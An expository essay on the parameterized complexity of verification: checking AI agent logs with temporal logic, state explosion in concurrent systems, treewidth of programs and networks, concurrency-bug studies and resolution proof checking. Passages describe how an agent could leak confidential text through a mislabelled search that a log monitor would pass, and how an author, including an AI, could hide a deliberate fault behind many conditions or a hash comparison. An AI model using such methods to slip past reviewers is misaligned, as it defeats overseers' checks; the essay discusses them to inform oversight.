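Researchers have extended this result to more and more classes of graphs. A class is nowhere dense if, for every radius r, there is a limit on the size of the cliques we can make from its graphs by deleting vertices and edges and shrinking connected pieces of radius at most r to single vertices. Nowhere dense classes include planar graphs, graphs of bounded treewidth and graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per vertex (*Flip-packability*, 2026). For classes that contain every subgraph of their members, first-order checking is in FPT exactly when the class is nowhere dense, under the usual assumption that first-order checking is not in FPT on all graphs.

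Some dense graphs are easy too. In a complete graph, every pair of vertices has an edge, so no formula can distinguish one vertex from another. A half-graph has vertices a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, with an edge between aᵢ and bⱼ exactly when i is at most j, so its edges encode an order. A class of graphs is monadically stable if no fixed first-order formula can define arbitrarily long orders in its graphs, even after we colour the vertices. The class of complete graphs is therefore monadically stable, unlike the class of half-graphs.

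Dreier, Eleftheriadis and colleagues (2023) proved in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Stable Graph Classes* that first-order checking is in FPT on every monadically stable class. They also showed that monadic stability is the exact boundary among hereditary classes (those closed under deleting vertices) that exclude some half-graph.

Half-graphs are fairly simple, so theorists suspected that first-order checking was tractable on a wider range of classes. A class is monadically dependent if first-order formulas cannot encode all graphs in its members. In November 2026, Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk (2026) proved in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* that first-order checking is in FPT on every such class. The matching hardness result was already known, so the question is now settled for all hereditary classes. Two months earlier, *Flip-packability*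 had described this boundary as a conjecture.

One part of the proof limits how many kinds of vertices a formula can distinguish. If we choose 20 reference vertices in an arbitrary graph, the other vertices may have up to 2^20 different sets of neighbors among them. In a monadically dependent class, the number of such sets is at most polynomial in the number of reference vertices. Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk prove a polynomial bound for adjacency and for everything else that formulas of fixed quantifier depth can express about a fixed number of vertices.

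These theorems are of little use for predicting practical running times. The class of all trees is nowhere dense, and Frick and Grohe's lower bound for first-order logic applies to trees, so f cannot be elementary under their assumption. The theorems also describe infinite classes, and any single database belongs to some class on which checking is tractable. To estimate how long checking will take on one database, an overseer needs a number measured on that database, such as the largest number of neighbours any element has.

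### Checking what an AI agent did

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A log of these actions is a single run, which makes it easier to check than a whole system. Consider a rule that after reading a confidential file, the agent sends nothing outside the company until a person approves. In LTL this takes seven symbols:

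G(read → (¬send W approve))

Here W means "until", except that the approval may never come, in which case the agent must never send anything. A program can read the log backwards and compute which parts of the formula hold from each entry on. Each value depends only on the current entry and the one after it, so a log with a million entries requires about seven million values. There is no factor of 2^|φ| because the program does not have to search through many possible runs.

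The program can also check this rule while the agent is working. It needs to store only one bit, which it sets when the agent reads a confidential file and clears when a person approves. If the agent tries to send something while the bit is set, the program can block the action.

A rule is harder to check when it compares entries. To check that every opened file is eventually closed, the program needs one bit for each open file. A rule about pairs of agents and files may need a bit for each pair, and a rule with k such variables may need up to n^k bits. Checking whether ten of the agents all exchanged messages with each other is an instance of the clique query. This search is still feasible if each agent contacts only a few others, because the number of neighbours is then a small parameter.

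Many rules, however, are hard to check because their meaning is hard to capture in labels and formulas, not because the check takes too much computation. The formula above relies on the log applying the labels "read", "send" and "approve" correctly. An agent could leak a confidential sentence by typing it into a search engine, and if the log records this as a search, the program will correctly report that the log satisfies the formula. Rules such as "do not mislead the user" or "stay within what the user intended" are harder still, because what counts as misleading depends on the context and on what the user believes, and no one has a formula for this that a program could evaluate on the log.

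An overseer could have another AI system label the entries, but errors then accumulate as the log gets longer. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks one harmless entry in a thousand as forbidden, independently of the others. A log with 10,000 harmless entries would then produce ten false alarms on average, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. The logical check is still exact and fast, but its result for the log is almost certain to be wrong.

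Other rules are precisely defined, but an overseer cannot settle them from one log. An overseer can't refute "The agent eventually replies" while the agent is still running. "The agent's public messages do not depend on the confidential file" is a claim about what the agent would have done if the file had been different. To check it, an overseer needs at least a second run, or access to the system that produced the log.

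## Why does checking get so much harder as components are added?

To establish that a system can never do something, an overseer has to consider every possible run, not just the one in a log. A model checker does this by searching the system's reachable states for a violation of the specification. The algorithm for linear temporal logic (LTL) takes time linear in the number of states, but each added component multiplies that number.

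Suppose a system has ten components with 20 states each. Its description lists 200 local states and the transitions between them. A global state specifies the states of all ten components at once, and there are 20^10 of these, or about 10^13. A program that visits a billion global states a second needs almost three hours to visit them all, and 1.3 terabytes of memory to store one bit for each. With twenty such components, there are about 10^26 global states, and the search takes over three billion years. Engineers call this exponential growth "state explosion".

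### Synchronized products

The standard model of such a system is a synchronized product. Each component has a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them. The system can take a step with label a only if every component has a transition labelled a from its current state, and then all components move together. A component that has no part in the step takes a transition from its current state back to itself.

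For example, suppose two workers share a lock. Each worker is idle or working, and the lock is free or taken. The label "take 1" moves worker 1 from idle to working and the lock from free to taken, while worker 2 stays as it is. "Release 1" does the reverse, and worker 2 has its own two labels. The product has eight global states. If both workers start idle and the lock starts free, the system can reach only three of them. The workers are never both working, because a worker can take the lock only when it is free.

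The basic question about a product is reachability, or whether the system can get from one given global state to another. If each of k components has at most n states, a search covers at most n^k global states, so reachability is in XP with k as the parameter. When k is unrestricted, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### As hard as a machine with k tape squares

To find out whether the exponent must depend on k, Demri and colleagues compared reachability with the problem of deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept using at most k tape squares, in any number of steps. They proved the two problems equivalent by giving parameterized reductions in both directions.

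The reduction from machines to products uses k+2 components. Each of the k tape squares has a component that stores its symbol, and the other two components store the machine's internal state and head position. Each label names a machine rule and a head position. Suppose a rule replaces symbol a with b, moves the head right and changes the internal state from q to r. If the head is on square 3, the matching label moves the third square's component from a to b, the head component from 3 to 4 and the state component from q to r. The machine can accept exactly when the product can reach the global state that represents acceptance.

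In the other direction, the machine writes each component's current state on a separate square. It guesses a label, then sweeps across the tape and replaces each component's state with one reached by a transition with that label. If some component has no such transition, that run fails. Otherwise the machine guesses another label, and it accepts once the tape holds the target state.

The machine problem and reachability are both AW[P]-hard. AW[P] is based on circuits, like the W-hierarchy, but two players take turns choosing the inputs and the weft has no limit, so it contains every level of the W-hierarchy. *Parameterized Problems Complete for Nondeterministic FPT time and Logarithmic Space* (2021) gives the exact class of the machine problem, XNL, and credits the proof to Chen and colleagues. XNL contains the problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with f(k)·log n bits of memory.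 For the ten components, such a program needs only 50 bits to store the current global state. An ordinary program can't guess the right labels, so it has to search for them.

Systems without any choices are hard too. Deciding whether a deterministic machine accepts with k squares is hard for AW[SAT], a class that also lies above the whole W-hierarchy. *Completeness Results for Parameterized Space Classes* (2013) shows that this version is complete for a class called XL. A program could follow the machine's only run, but that run may be extremely long. For instance, the ten components can act as the digits of a base-20 counter that passes through all 10^13 global states.

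Demri and colleagues found that reachability stays equally hard if there are only two labels, if every component is deterministic, or if only two components move at each step. They also classified other questions about products, with k and the length of the formula together as the parameter:

| What to check | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Some run satisfies a formula with only "next", "or" and basic properties | W[1]-complete |
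| Some run satisfies an LTL formula | Equivalent to reachability |
| The system satisfies a mu-calculus formula | XP-complete |

Checking LTL formulas is no harder than checking reachability because the automaton for the formula adds only one component. Checking is W[1]-complete even for formulas with only "next" and "or", which can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead. The reduction from machines works because a machine that runs for k steps uses only about k tape squares, so a product of about k components can simulate it, and a formula with k "next" operators can express that it has accepted. Limiting both the components and the steps therefore does not put the problem in FPT.

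The mu-calculus is a logic whose formulas can describe strategies, such as being able to answer every move of an opponent forever. One formula of fixed length expresses that two systems can match each other's moves forever. An overseer would have to check this when asked whether a rewritten system behaves exactly like the old one. This check is already XP-complete when the two systems are products with two labels. Since FPT is strictly smaller than XP, checking mu-calculus formulas on products is provably not in FPT, even when the formula's length is fixed.

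Demri and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of a tractable algorithm for products of components, even when the number of components, k, varies much less than their size, n. An algorithm whose running time grows as n^k can still be useful when k is very small. If each component has 1,000 states and the algorithm checks a billion global states a second, three components take a second, four take about 17 minutes and five take about 12 days.

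Small components also make checking easier. Chini, Kolberg and colleagues (2016), in *On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching*, point out that the problem is in FPT when the parameter includes both the number of components t and their maximum size a, because the product has about a^t states. They derive a matching lower bound from the clique problem in Szeider's hypothesis. So even with both parameters, the algorithm can't do much better in the worst case than list the global states.

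### Limiting how often threads take turns

Threads are components of a program that take turns running and communicate through shared memory. If threads can call procedures recursively, their stacks of unfinished calls can grow without limit, and reachability becomes undecidable. *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (Qadeer and Rehof, 2005) shows that limiting the number of contexts makes reachability decidable. A context is an uninterrupted sequence of actions by one thread, so a run with k contexts has k−1 switches between threads.

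Only one thread's stack changes during a context. That thread may be able to reach infinitely many stacks, but a finite automaton can describe them all. The algorithm computes this automaton, then tries switching to each thread with each value that the shared memory may have at that point. Each further context multiplies the bound on the running time by roughly the number of threads times the number of memory values, which is 300 for three threads and 100 values. The algorithm can also handle programs that create new threads as they run, because Qadeer and Rehof show how to replace them with programs that have k+1 threads.

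The method finds every error that needs at most k contexts, however long each context lasts, but it can miss errors that need more. Qadeer and Rehof describe a crash in a transaction manager that needed four switches between threads. One thread was removing a finished transaction from a list while a timer thread removed the same transaction because it had expired. The crash occurred only if the threads interrupted each other at several precise points between checking a link in the list and using it. An earlier tool, KISS, could not find this crash because it could explore at most two switches.

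Chini and colleagues studied which parameters make this problem tractable for threads with finitely many states. The number of switches s is not enough, because the problem is then W[1]-complete, and it remains so when the number of threads is added to the parameter. Adding the number m of values the shared memory can hold puts the problem in FPT.

The algorithm tries all m^(s+1) sequences of memory values at the ends of the contexts. For each sequence, it has to divide the s+1 contexts among the threads so that every thread can perform its share. It adds the threads one at a time and records which of the 2^(s+1) subsets of contexts they can cover together. With four switches and two on/off flags as memory, m is 4 and the exponential factor is 4^5·2^5, or about 33,000. But m doubles with every flag, so with twenty flags m is about a million and m^5 alone is about 10^30.

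Under the ETH, no algorithm solves the problem in f(s)·n^o(s/log s) steps. Chini and colleagues prove this by starting from the problem of finding a copy of a small graph inside a large one. They use one thread for each edge of the small graph and about two switches per thread. If the reported refutations of the ETH are correct, this proof no longer supports the bound. A weaker bound would still hold under Szeider's hypothesis. The construction needs about k² switches for a clique of k vertices, so the bound for clique rules out f(s)·n^o(√s) steps.

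The problem probably has no polynomial kernel, even when the parameter combines the number of switches s and the memory size m. To show this, Chini and colleagues pack a long list of 3-SAT formulas into one program. One thread picks a formula and tries to satisfy its clauses, while other threads store the values of the variables. Both s and m depend only on the size of a single formula, so a polynomial kernel would compress the whole list.

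A fixed schedule makes it easier to handle many threads. If the threads run in a fixed cycle and each gets s turns, the running time is about m^(4s) times a polynomial, and the number of threads appears only in the polynomial.

### Checking one component at a time

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. To prove one, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (Namjoshi, 2013) avoids listing global states by splitting the invariant into one local condition per component. Each condition can involve only that component's own state and the variables it shares with its neighbours. The condition must hold at the start, and the component's own steps must preserve it. A neighbour's steps must also preserve it whenever both components satisfied their conditions beforehand. This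 is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each component relies on the conditions proved for the others.

A program can compute the strictest such conditions by starting with no local states allowed and adding states until nothing changes. This takes on the order of N²·L³·D steps, where N is the number of components, L is the number of local states (including the values of shared variables) and D is the largest number of connections any component has. For ten components in a ring with L = 20, this is about 1.6 million steps, compared with 10^13 global states for ten components of 20 states each.

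Namjoshi's main example is the dining philosophers, who sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours and need both adjacent forks to eat. The goal is to prove that two neighbours never eat at the same time. The local condition for each philosopher implies that the philosopher holds both forks whenever they are eating. Neighbours share a fork, so they can't both be eating. SPIN, a widely used model checker, ran out of memory at about ten philosophers, while a program based on local conditions handled 3,000 in about a second.

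If the local conditions imply the specification, the system has no violation, so this method misses no errors. But it can fail to prove that a correct system is correct. Suppose the lock in the example with two workers is a shared variable. Each worker's condition has to allow that worker to be working while the lock is taken. Together these conditions allow both workers to be working at once. The program therefore also has to allow for worker 2 releasing the lock while worker 1 is still working, and it ends up with conditions that allow everything.

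We can repair the proof by adding a variable, "last", that records which worker took the lock most recently. The condition for each worker is now that the worker is working exactly when the lock is taken and "last" is set to that worker. Since "last" can't be set to both workers, the two are never working at the same time.

Namjoshi describes a heuristic that finds such variables by analyzing failed proofs and turning part of a component's internal state into a shared variable. It always succeeds eventually for finite-state systems, but in the worst case it shares all of the internal state, and the computation becomes a search through all global states. The amount of state a proof needs to share therefore acts like a parameter, but nobody knows its value before finding a proof. Namjoshi lists as an open question why some protocols suit this method better than others, and notes that the usual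 answer, "loose coupling", has no precise definition.

*Model Checking Synchronized Products of Infinite Transition Systems* (Wöhrle and Thomas, 2007) defines one kind of loose coupling for components with infinitely many states. Roughly, each component may take unlimited steps on its own but can synchronize with the others in only finitely many ways. Then questions about the combined system in first-order logic with reachability reduce to questions about the separate components. If even one component can synchronize in infinitely many ways, such questions can be undecidable. The theorem concerns decidability and does not guarantee a fast algorithm.

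Local conditions can also serve as a certificate. If an AI system supplies them, along with any extra variables, the overseer doesn't have to search for them and can check them one pair of neighbours at a time.

### Many identical components

If all ten components run the same program and are interchangeable, a checker only needs to track how many are in each of the 20 states. This leaves about 20 million combinations instead of 10^13. Most networks have less symmetry. Rotating a ring of ten components leaves the system unchanged, but swapping two of them usually changes it, so symmetry reduces the number of combinations by at most a factor of ten.

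Local conditions make better use of the ring's symmetry. Every philosopher has one neighbour on each side, so the conditions all have the same form and a program needs to compute only one. The result does not depend on the size of the ring. For irregular networks, Namjoshi tracks only whether each philosopher holds all of its forks, and obtains a single proof that covers every network.

Another way to extend a result to every size is to find a cutoff, a number c such that if all systems with up to c components satisfy the specification, all larger ones do too. No program can find a cutoff for every system, because checking all sizes at once is undecidable in general, even if each component has only a few states. Researchers have therefore proved cutoffs only for particular kinds of system.

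Mazur and Lowe (2012), in *A Type Reduction Theory for Systems with Replicated Components*, calculate a similar threshold B for fully symmetric systems whose specifications meet certain conditions. B depends only on how the specification is written. Their method keeps B components distinct and treats all others as if they had the same identity. If the simplified model satisfies the specification, so does every system with more than B components, and a model checker can test the smaller sizes directly. If the simplified model violates the specification, the simplification may have caused the violation, so the method can reject correct systems.

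Checking can even be easier when any number of identical components is allowed than when the number is fixed. In *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification*, Chini, Meyer and Saivasan (2018) study whether a leader thread that shares one variable with identical contributor threads can reach an unsafe state for some number of contributors. For finite-state threads this problem is NP-complete, whereas reachability for a given list of threads is PSPACE-complete.

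The reason is that contributors can copy each other. If one of them can write a value to the shared variable, any number of others can follow the same path and wait just before the write. Once a contributor has written a value, that value remains available whenever another thread needs to read it. The algorithm therefore only has to track when each value first appears, not how many contributors are in each state.

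When the parameter is the number C of states in a contributor, the problem can be solved in 2^C steps times a polynomial. For C = 20, the exponential factor is about a million. The problem is also fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the parameter combines the number L of leader states with the number D of memory values, but the bound is then (L·(D+1))^(L·D)·D^D, which is about 10^21 for five leader states and three memory values. With L or D alone as the parameter, the problem is W[1]-hard.

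A "no" answer covers every number of contributors, so the method misses no errors of this kind, but a "yes" answer may involve more contributors than the real system will ever have.

### Limiting the number of steps

Bounded model checking looks only for errors that occur within b steps. A program writes a propositional formula that describes a run of b steps ending in an error, and a satisfiability solver looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. For the ten components and b = 100, the formula needs 50 variables for each of 101 global states, or 5,050 in total, plus some to encode the labels. The formula avoids listing all 10^13 states, but satisfiability is NP-complete, so the solver may still take exponential time.

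A satisfying assignment describes a run of the model that leads to an error. If none exists, the system has no error within b steps, but it may have one later. The method is complete once b is large enough that every reachable state can be reached within b steps. For the base-20 counter, this takes about 10^13 steps, so any practical bound would be too small to find an error in its last state.

As far as anyone knows, limiting the number of steps doesn't bring reachability into FPT with k as the parameter either. For machines with k tape squares and a time limit T, where the input is at least T symbols long, the problem is complete for XNLP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve in f(k)·n^c steps and f(k)·log n bits of memory.

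Errors in software often appear only after many steps, and *Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Programs* (2005) warns that the formula that encodes those steps may be too large for a solver. The tool in *Context-Bounded Model Checking with ESBMC 1.17* (2012) limits the number of context switches and how far it unfolds the program. It can therefore miss an error that needs only one switch if that error lies too deep in a loop.

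## Are these parameters small in existing software and hardware?

Treewidth is small for the control flow of most programs but large for most big networks. In published samples, nearly all concurrency bugs need only one or two threads to occur, but these samples contain only bugs that somebody found.

### The control flow of programs

A control-flow graph has one vertex for each step of a procedure and an edge wherever execution can pass directly from one step to another. In 1998 Mikkel Thorup published a proof that this graph has treewidth at most 6 for every C program without "goto", however long the program is.

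If a program has only sequences, "if" statements and simple loops, every block has one entrance and one exit, and the program's control-flow graph has treewidth at most 2. C has four other constructs that affect control flow. "Break" exits a loop, "continue" jumps back to its start, "return" leaves the procedure, and short-circuit evaluation skips the rest of a condition once its outcome is clear. Each construct adds at most 1 to the width, however often the program uses it. For example, all the "continue" statements of one loop jump to the same place, so adding that place to the loop's bags is enough.

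The same reasoning gives a bound of 3 for Pascal and 5 for Modula-2. *On the Tree Width of Ada Programs* gives 6 for Ada programs without gotos or labelled loops. The bound for C needed correcting because some variants of the language allow a treewidth of 7. *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 7 for structured programs in general.

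Most code stays well below these limits. Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle (*The Treewidth of Java Programs*, 2002) applied Thorup's construction to 9,387 procedures from 15 packages of Java's standard library. The construction produces a decomposition whose width is an upper bound on the treewidth. The average width was 2.7, and only one procedure reached 5. For 3,135 procedures from seven application programs, the average was 2.58. *Faster Algorithms for Algebraic Path Properties in RSMs with Constant Treewidth* (2014) used a different tool on real Java applications and found that the width never exceeded 4 and did not grow with the size of the graph.

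Java has no "goto", but it lets programmers label a loop and jump out of several nested loops at once. Gustedt and colleagues proved that a procedure with k labels can have treewidth at least 2k+1, so the treewidth of Java programs has no general bound. Only about 0.13% of the library's procedures used such jumps. The study left out exceptions, which interrupt a program's normal flow when something goes wrong.

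Even a treewidth this small may not make a problem easy. A program runs faster when it keeps its variables in the processor's registers, but two variables in use at the same time cannot share a register. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier exact algorithms for deciding whether all variables fit could handle at most 8 registers, while common processors have 16. Their algorithm handles 20. It uses a decomposition that fits control-flow graphs exactly, whereas many graphs of treewidth 7 are not the control-flow graph of any program.

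A control-flow graph also leaves out the data. *Feasibility of Optimizations Requiring Bounded Treewidth* (2020) examined data-flow graphs, which link each value to the computations that use it. Their treewidth can grow without limit as more variables are in use at once, although modular design usually limits this growth. Neither graph records the values themselves. A procedure with 20 steps and one 64-bit counter has up to 4×10^20 states, even if its control-flow graph has treewidth 2.

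### Simple connections, complicated behaviour

*Treewidth in Verification* (Ferrara, Pan and Vardi, 2005) distinguishes two graphs that describe a system of communicating components. The communication graph has one vertex per component and an edge between components that communicate directly. The state graph has one vertex per global state. Physical constraints often limit which components can be connected, so it is realistic to assume that the communication graph has small treewidth, but there is little reason to expect this of the state graph.

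For example, the state graph of a counter that runs from 1 to 1,000 is a path, which has treewidth 1. If two such counters can advance independently, their combined states form a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which has treewidth 1,000.

The communication graph is the one likely to be simple, so Ferrara, Pan and Vardi asked how much its treewidth helps. They began with the result that a formula of bounded treewidth has a compact representation as a decision diagram, which model checkers use to store large sets of states. But the advantage disappears when a model checker computes which states can follow a given set, or copies the formula once for each time step. For example, if 100 components in a row each react to their neighbours, a formula that describes 100 steps has variables for every component at every step. These variables form a grid-like graph with treewidth at least 100.

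Like synchronized products, components in a row can simulate a Turing machine's tape. If the component under the head stores the machine's internal state, each step involves only neighbours. The communication graph then has treewidth 1, yet reachability is still PSPACE-complete. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi conclude that small treewidth in the communication graph is a realistic assumption but brings little benefit.

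### Networks and databases

Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 data sets with up to several million vertices. Computing exact values would have taken too long, so they calculated upper and lower bounds and allowed at least two weeks for each data set.

For the upper bound, a program repeatedly picks a vertex with few neighbours, joins those neighbours to each other and deletes the vertex. This gives a valid decomposition whose width is the largest number of neighbours any vertex had when the program deleted it. For the lower bound, the program repeatedly merges a vertex into one of its neighbours, which never increases the treewidth, and records the smallest number of neighbours any vertex has at each step.

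| Network | Vertices | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| California roads | 1,965,206 | 5 | 252 |
| Paris infrastructure | 4,325,486 | 55 | 521 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Wikipedia | 252,335 | 1,007 | 19,876 |
| LiveJournal (social network) | 3,997,962 | 360 | 919,532 |

The gaps between the bounds are wide, but the lower bounds alone rule out most uses of the algorithms for small treewidth. With the power grid's decomposition of width 18, a table for 3-colouring has at most 3^19 entries, or about a billion. At treewidth 55, the maximum is 3^56, or about 5×10^26. The Facebook sample has fewer vertices than the power grid but at least seven times its treewidth, so the number of vertices is not a reliable guide to treewidth.

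Even genealogies are not always very tree-like. The genealogy of European royalty, with 3,007 people, has treewidth between 11 and 24, partly because cousins married each other.

Removing the tree-like outer parts of a network can still help. In infrastructure networks, the remaining core can be as small as 10% of the original. In social networks, joining the neighbours of each deleted vertex adds so many edges that the core can become hundreds of times larger than the original, unless the program stops early.

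The queries people run on graph databases are much simpler than the data. Maniu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million queries in which almost all had treewidth 1, fewer than 0.003% had treewidth 2, and only one had treewidth 3. A query's treewidth determines the exponent in its evaluation time, so that exponent is nearly always 2.

### How many threads does a bug need?

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs, errors that appear only when threads interleave in particular ways. The bugs came from the database server MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice. For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of memory accesses that always triggers it when performed in a certain order.

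Enforcing an order between two threads was enough to trigger 96% of the bugs, although the servers can run hundreds of threads at once. For 92%, the order involved at most four memory accesses. Of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, 66% involved only one variable. Nearly all of the 31 deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, needed at most two threads and two resources.

The search is polynomial when these numbers are fixed, but they appear in the exponent. There are about 10^12 ways to pick four memory accesses in order from a run of 1,000, and about 10^24 from a run of a million. The tester also has to choose an input that makes the program reach the faulty code.

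Madanlal Musuvathi and Shaz Qadeer proposed searching for bugs in multithreaded programs by starting with the schedules that have the fewest preemptions. A preemption is a switch away from a thread that could have continued, so switches that happen because a thread has finished or must wait don't count. Two threads that take 100 steps each and never wait can interleave in about 9×10^58 ways, but only 19,802 of these have at most two preemptions, and about 980,000 have at most three. The search is practical as long as the bug needs only a few preemptions.

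*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the small number of threads in a different kind of software. One or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5% of the 200 bugs it analysed, which developers had fixed between January 2019 and June 2023. However, 27.5% of the bugs appeared only if the hardware also sent a particular interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its current work. Hardware was also an obstacle for Syzbot, a service that continuously tests the kernel, whose virtual machines could not trigger 45% of the bugs. Counting only threads would therefore underestimate how hard these bugs are to reproduce.

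### How many conditions does a failure need?

Failures in programs without threads can also depend on a combination of conditions, such as a particular setting and a particular input. Combinatorial interaction testing is based on the assumption that most failures require only a few conditions at once. Rick Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo tested this assumption by counting the conditions needed to trigger recorded failures.

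A program with 100 on/off settings has about 10^30 configurations. Suppose every failure depends on at most four settings. There are about 63 million combinations of four settings and their values, and a random test misses any particular one with probability 15/16. After 279 random tests, the expected number of missed combinations is below one, so some set of 279 tests covers every combination. If failures may depend on up to six settings, about 1,600 tests are enough.

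In general, t conditions and n settings require roughly 2^t·t·ln n tests. Since n appears only inside the logarithm and is not raised to the power t, adding settings requires few extra tests. Each test still requires running the program, and someone has to recognize a wrong result.

### The bugs that nobody found

The studies of program treewidth measured whole packages of code, but the studies of bugs could include only bugs that somebody had found, reported and explained. Bugs that need few threads are probably easier to find.

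Suppose a program contains 100 bugs that need two threads to trigger and 100 that need five. If testers find 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, 94% of the known bugs will need only two threads, even though half of all the bugs need five. Most of the undiscovered bugs would need five.

The samples also exclude bugs in other ways. Lu and colleagues searched the bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock", and kept only reports that clearly described the cause. They note that users under-report concurrency bugs because the failures are hard to reproduce. Gong and colleagues checked their keyword filter on 100 random changes to the kernel. Five fixed concurrency bugs, and the filter missed two of those because their descriptions did not mention concurrency.

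Gong and colleagues also found that the concurrency bugs in their sample had survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for typical kernel bugs, so even the bugs that developers eventually found were hard to find. Testing tools could make the bias worse, since many explore only the kinds of interleaving that earlier studies found common. The tools can't fully explain the kernel results, because developers had found by hand about two-thirds of the bugs whose discovery Gong and colleagues could trace. But people may also overlook bugs that involve many threads, and we can't tell from either study how many they missed.

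### Faults placed on purpose

Accidental bugs may need few threads or conditions to trigger them because programmers tend to overlook one interaction at a time. That reason doesn't apply to a fault that a program's author, human or AI, has hidden deliberately. An author who knows that testers cover all combinations of six settings can make the fault depend on 40. Adding those conditions takes a few lines of code, but covering every combination of 40 on/off settings takes at least 2^40 tests, or about 10^12.

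A reviewer reading the code might notice such a long list of conditions. To prevent this, the author can have the program compute a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled summary that is practically impossible to reverse) and compare it with a stored value. The reviewer can see the comparison but can't feasibly work out which input triggers the fault.

An author could also increase a program's treewidth, for example by using many labelled jumps in Java. The low averages in existing code reflect programmers' habits and would not prevent this. But an overseer can measure the width of a decomposition before accepting the code and reject any procedure that exceeds a limit or uses labelled jumps. The overseer can't similarly limit the number of conditions needed to trigger a hidden fault, because nobody can measure that number without first finding the fault.

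## What sets the cost of checking a proof?

An overseer who can't find a hidden fault in a program by testing can instead ask its author for a proof that the program has none. If the proof spells out every step under simple rules, a computer can check it in time roughly proportional to its length. If the proof leaves steps out, the overseer has to find them, and finding even a short proof can be as hard as finding a clique.

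### Length, depth and width

Resolution is a basic proof system for propositional logic. It works on clauses, which are sets of literals (variables or their negations) of which at least one must be true. Its only rule takes one clause that contains x and another that contains ¬x, and combines their other literals into a new clause. A proof that reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, is called a refutation and shows that the original clauses cannot all be true.

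Fellows, Szeider and Wrightson, in *On Finding Short Resolution Refutations and Small Unsatisfiable Subsets*, use the clauses {x}, {¬x, y, z}, {¬x, y, ¬z}, {¬y, z} and {¬y, ¬z} as an example. Four steps refute them:

1. {¬x, y, z} and {¬x, y, ¬z} give {¬x, y}.
2. {¬y, z} and {¬y, ¬z} give {¬y}.
3. {¬x, y} and {¬y} give {¬x}.
4. {x} and {¬x} give the empty clause.

The length of a refutation is its number of steps, which is 4 here. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step uses the result of the one before. Steps 1, 3 and 4 form such a chain, so the depth is 3. Its width is the number of literals in its largest clause, which is also 3. A checker compares each new clause with the two it came from, so its running time is roughly the length times the width.

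### Finding a short refutation

Fellows and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of clauses has a refutation of at most k steps is W[1]-complete, like finding a short accepting run of a nondeterministic machine. They proved hardness by turning a graph into clauses whose shortest refutation shows whether the graph has a clique of k vertices.

The construction has k numbered slots, one for each member of the clique. A long starting clause contains one literal for each slot and one for each pair of slots. A step that removes a pair's literal must use an edge of the graph, and it adds two markers that record which vertex went into which slot. A step that removes a slot's literal must use a vertex for that slot, and it adds one such marker. Each distinct marker then takes one more step to remove. The refutation is shortest if all the steps use the same vertex for any given slot, which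 is possible exactly when those vertices form a clique.

For k = 10, the shortest refutation takes 65 steps, with 45 for the pairs, 10 for the slots and 10 for the markers. Finding it in a graph with 10,000 vertices means finding a clique of ten, which is hard because there are so many ways to choose ten vertices. A computer can check the refutation almost instantly because the ten vertices are already chosen, and it only has to read 65 new clauses with at most 56 literals each.

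If 73 steps are allowed, the search is trivial because we can name the same edge for every pair. This leaves at most 18 distinct markers instead of 10, so the clauses contradict each other whenever the graph has an edge, and only the last eight steps are hard to eliminate.

A 73-step proof would serve an overseer as well as a 65-step one, but finding a proof of any reasonable length can also be hard. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) shows that it is NP-hard to find a refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. So it matters a great deal whether the AI system supplies the proof or leaves the overseer to find it.

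Limiting the width gives a simple search method: a program derives every clause it can with at most w literals until it reaches the empty clause or finds nothing new. With 1,000 variables, there are about 1.3 billion possible clauses of three literals and 2.6×10^14 of five. *On the Complexity of Finding Narrow Proofs* (2012) proves that finding a refutation of width w is XP-complete, so no algorithm can remove w from the exponent. Unlike the result for length, this result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

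The structure of the clauses can make both tasks easier. Fellows and colleagues proved that the search for a k-step refutation is in FPT if the graph joining each clause to its variables is planar, or if clauses have bounded size and each variable occurs in a bounded number of them. If this graph has small treewidth t and the clauses are short, a short refutation is also guaranteed to exist. *Short Resolution Refutations for CNFs with Bounded Weighted Incidence Treewidth* (2026) bounds its length by g(t)·(n+m)² for n variables and m clauses, where g is a function of t.

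### Proofs with gaps

Most proofs people write leave out steps that a knowledgeable reader can restore. If a program has to restore them by brute-force search, its running time depends mainly on the length of the longest gap.

Suppose 1,000 clauses are available at some point in a resolution proof. The next step combines two of them, so there are about 500,000 pairs to try. At a billion tries a second, a program can fill a one-step gap in under a millisecond. Two missing steps in a row allow about 2.5×10^11 combinations, which take four minutes to try, and three allow about 10^17, which take four years. Twenty separate one-step gaps together need only ten million tries.

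With m gaps of at most g steps each, the bound is about m·n^(2g), so it grows linearly with the number of gaps, while their size determines the exponent of n. The W[1]-hardness of finding short refutations suggests that no general method can keep gap size out of that exponent. Mathematicians who are familiar with the subject do much better because they know which few facts are likely to be relevant. If a search fails, the overseer doesn't know whether the claim is false or the gap is just longer than expected.

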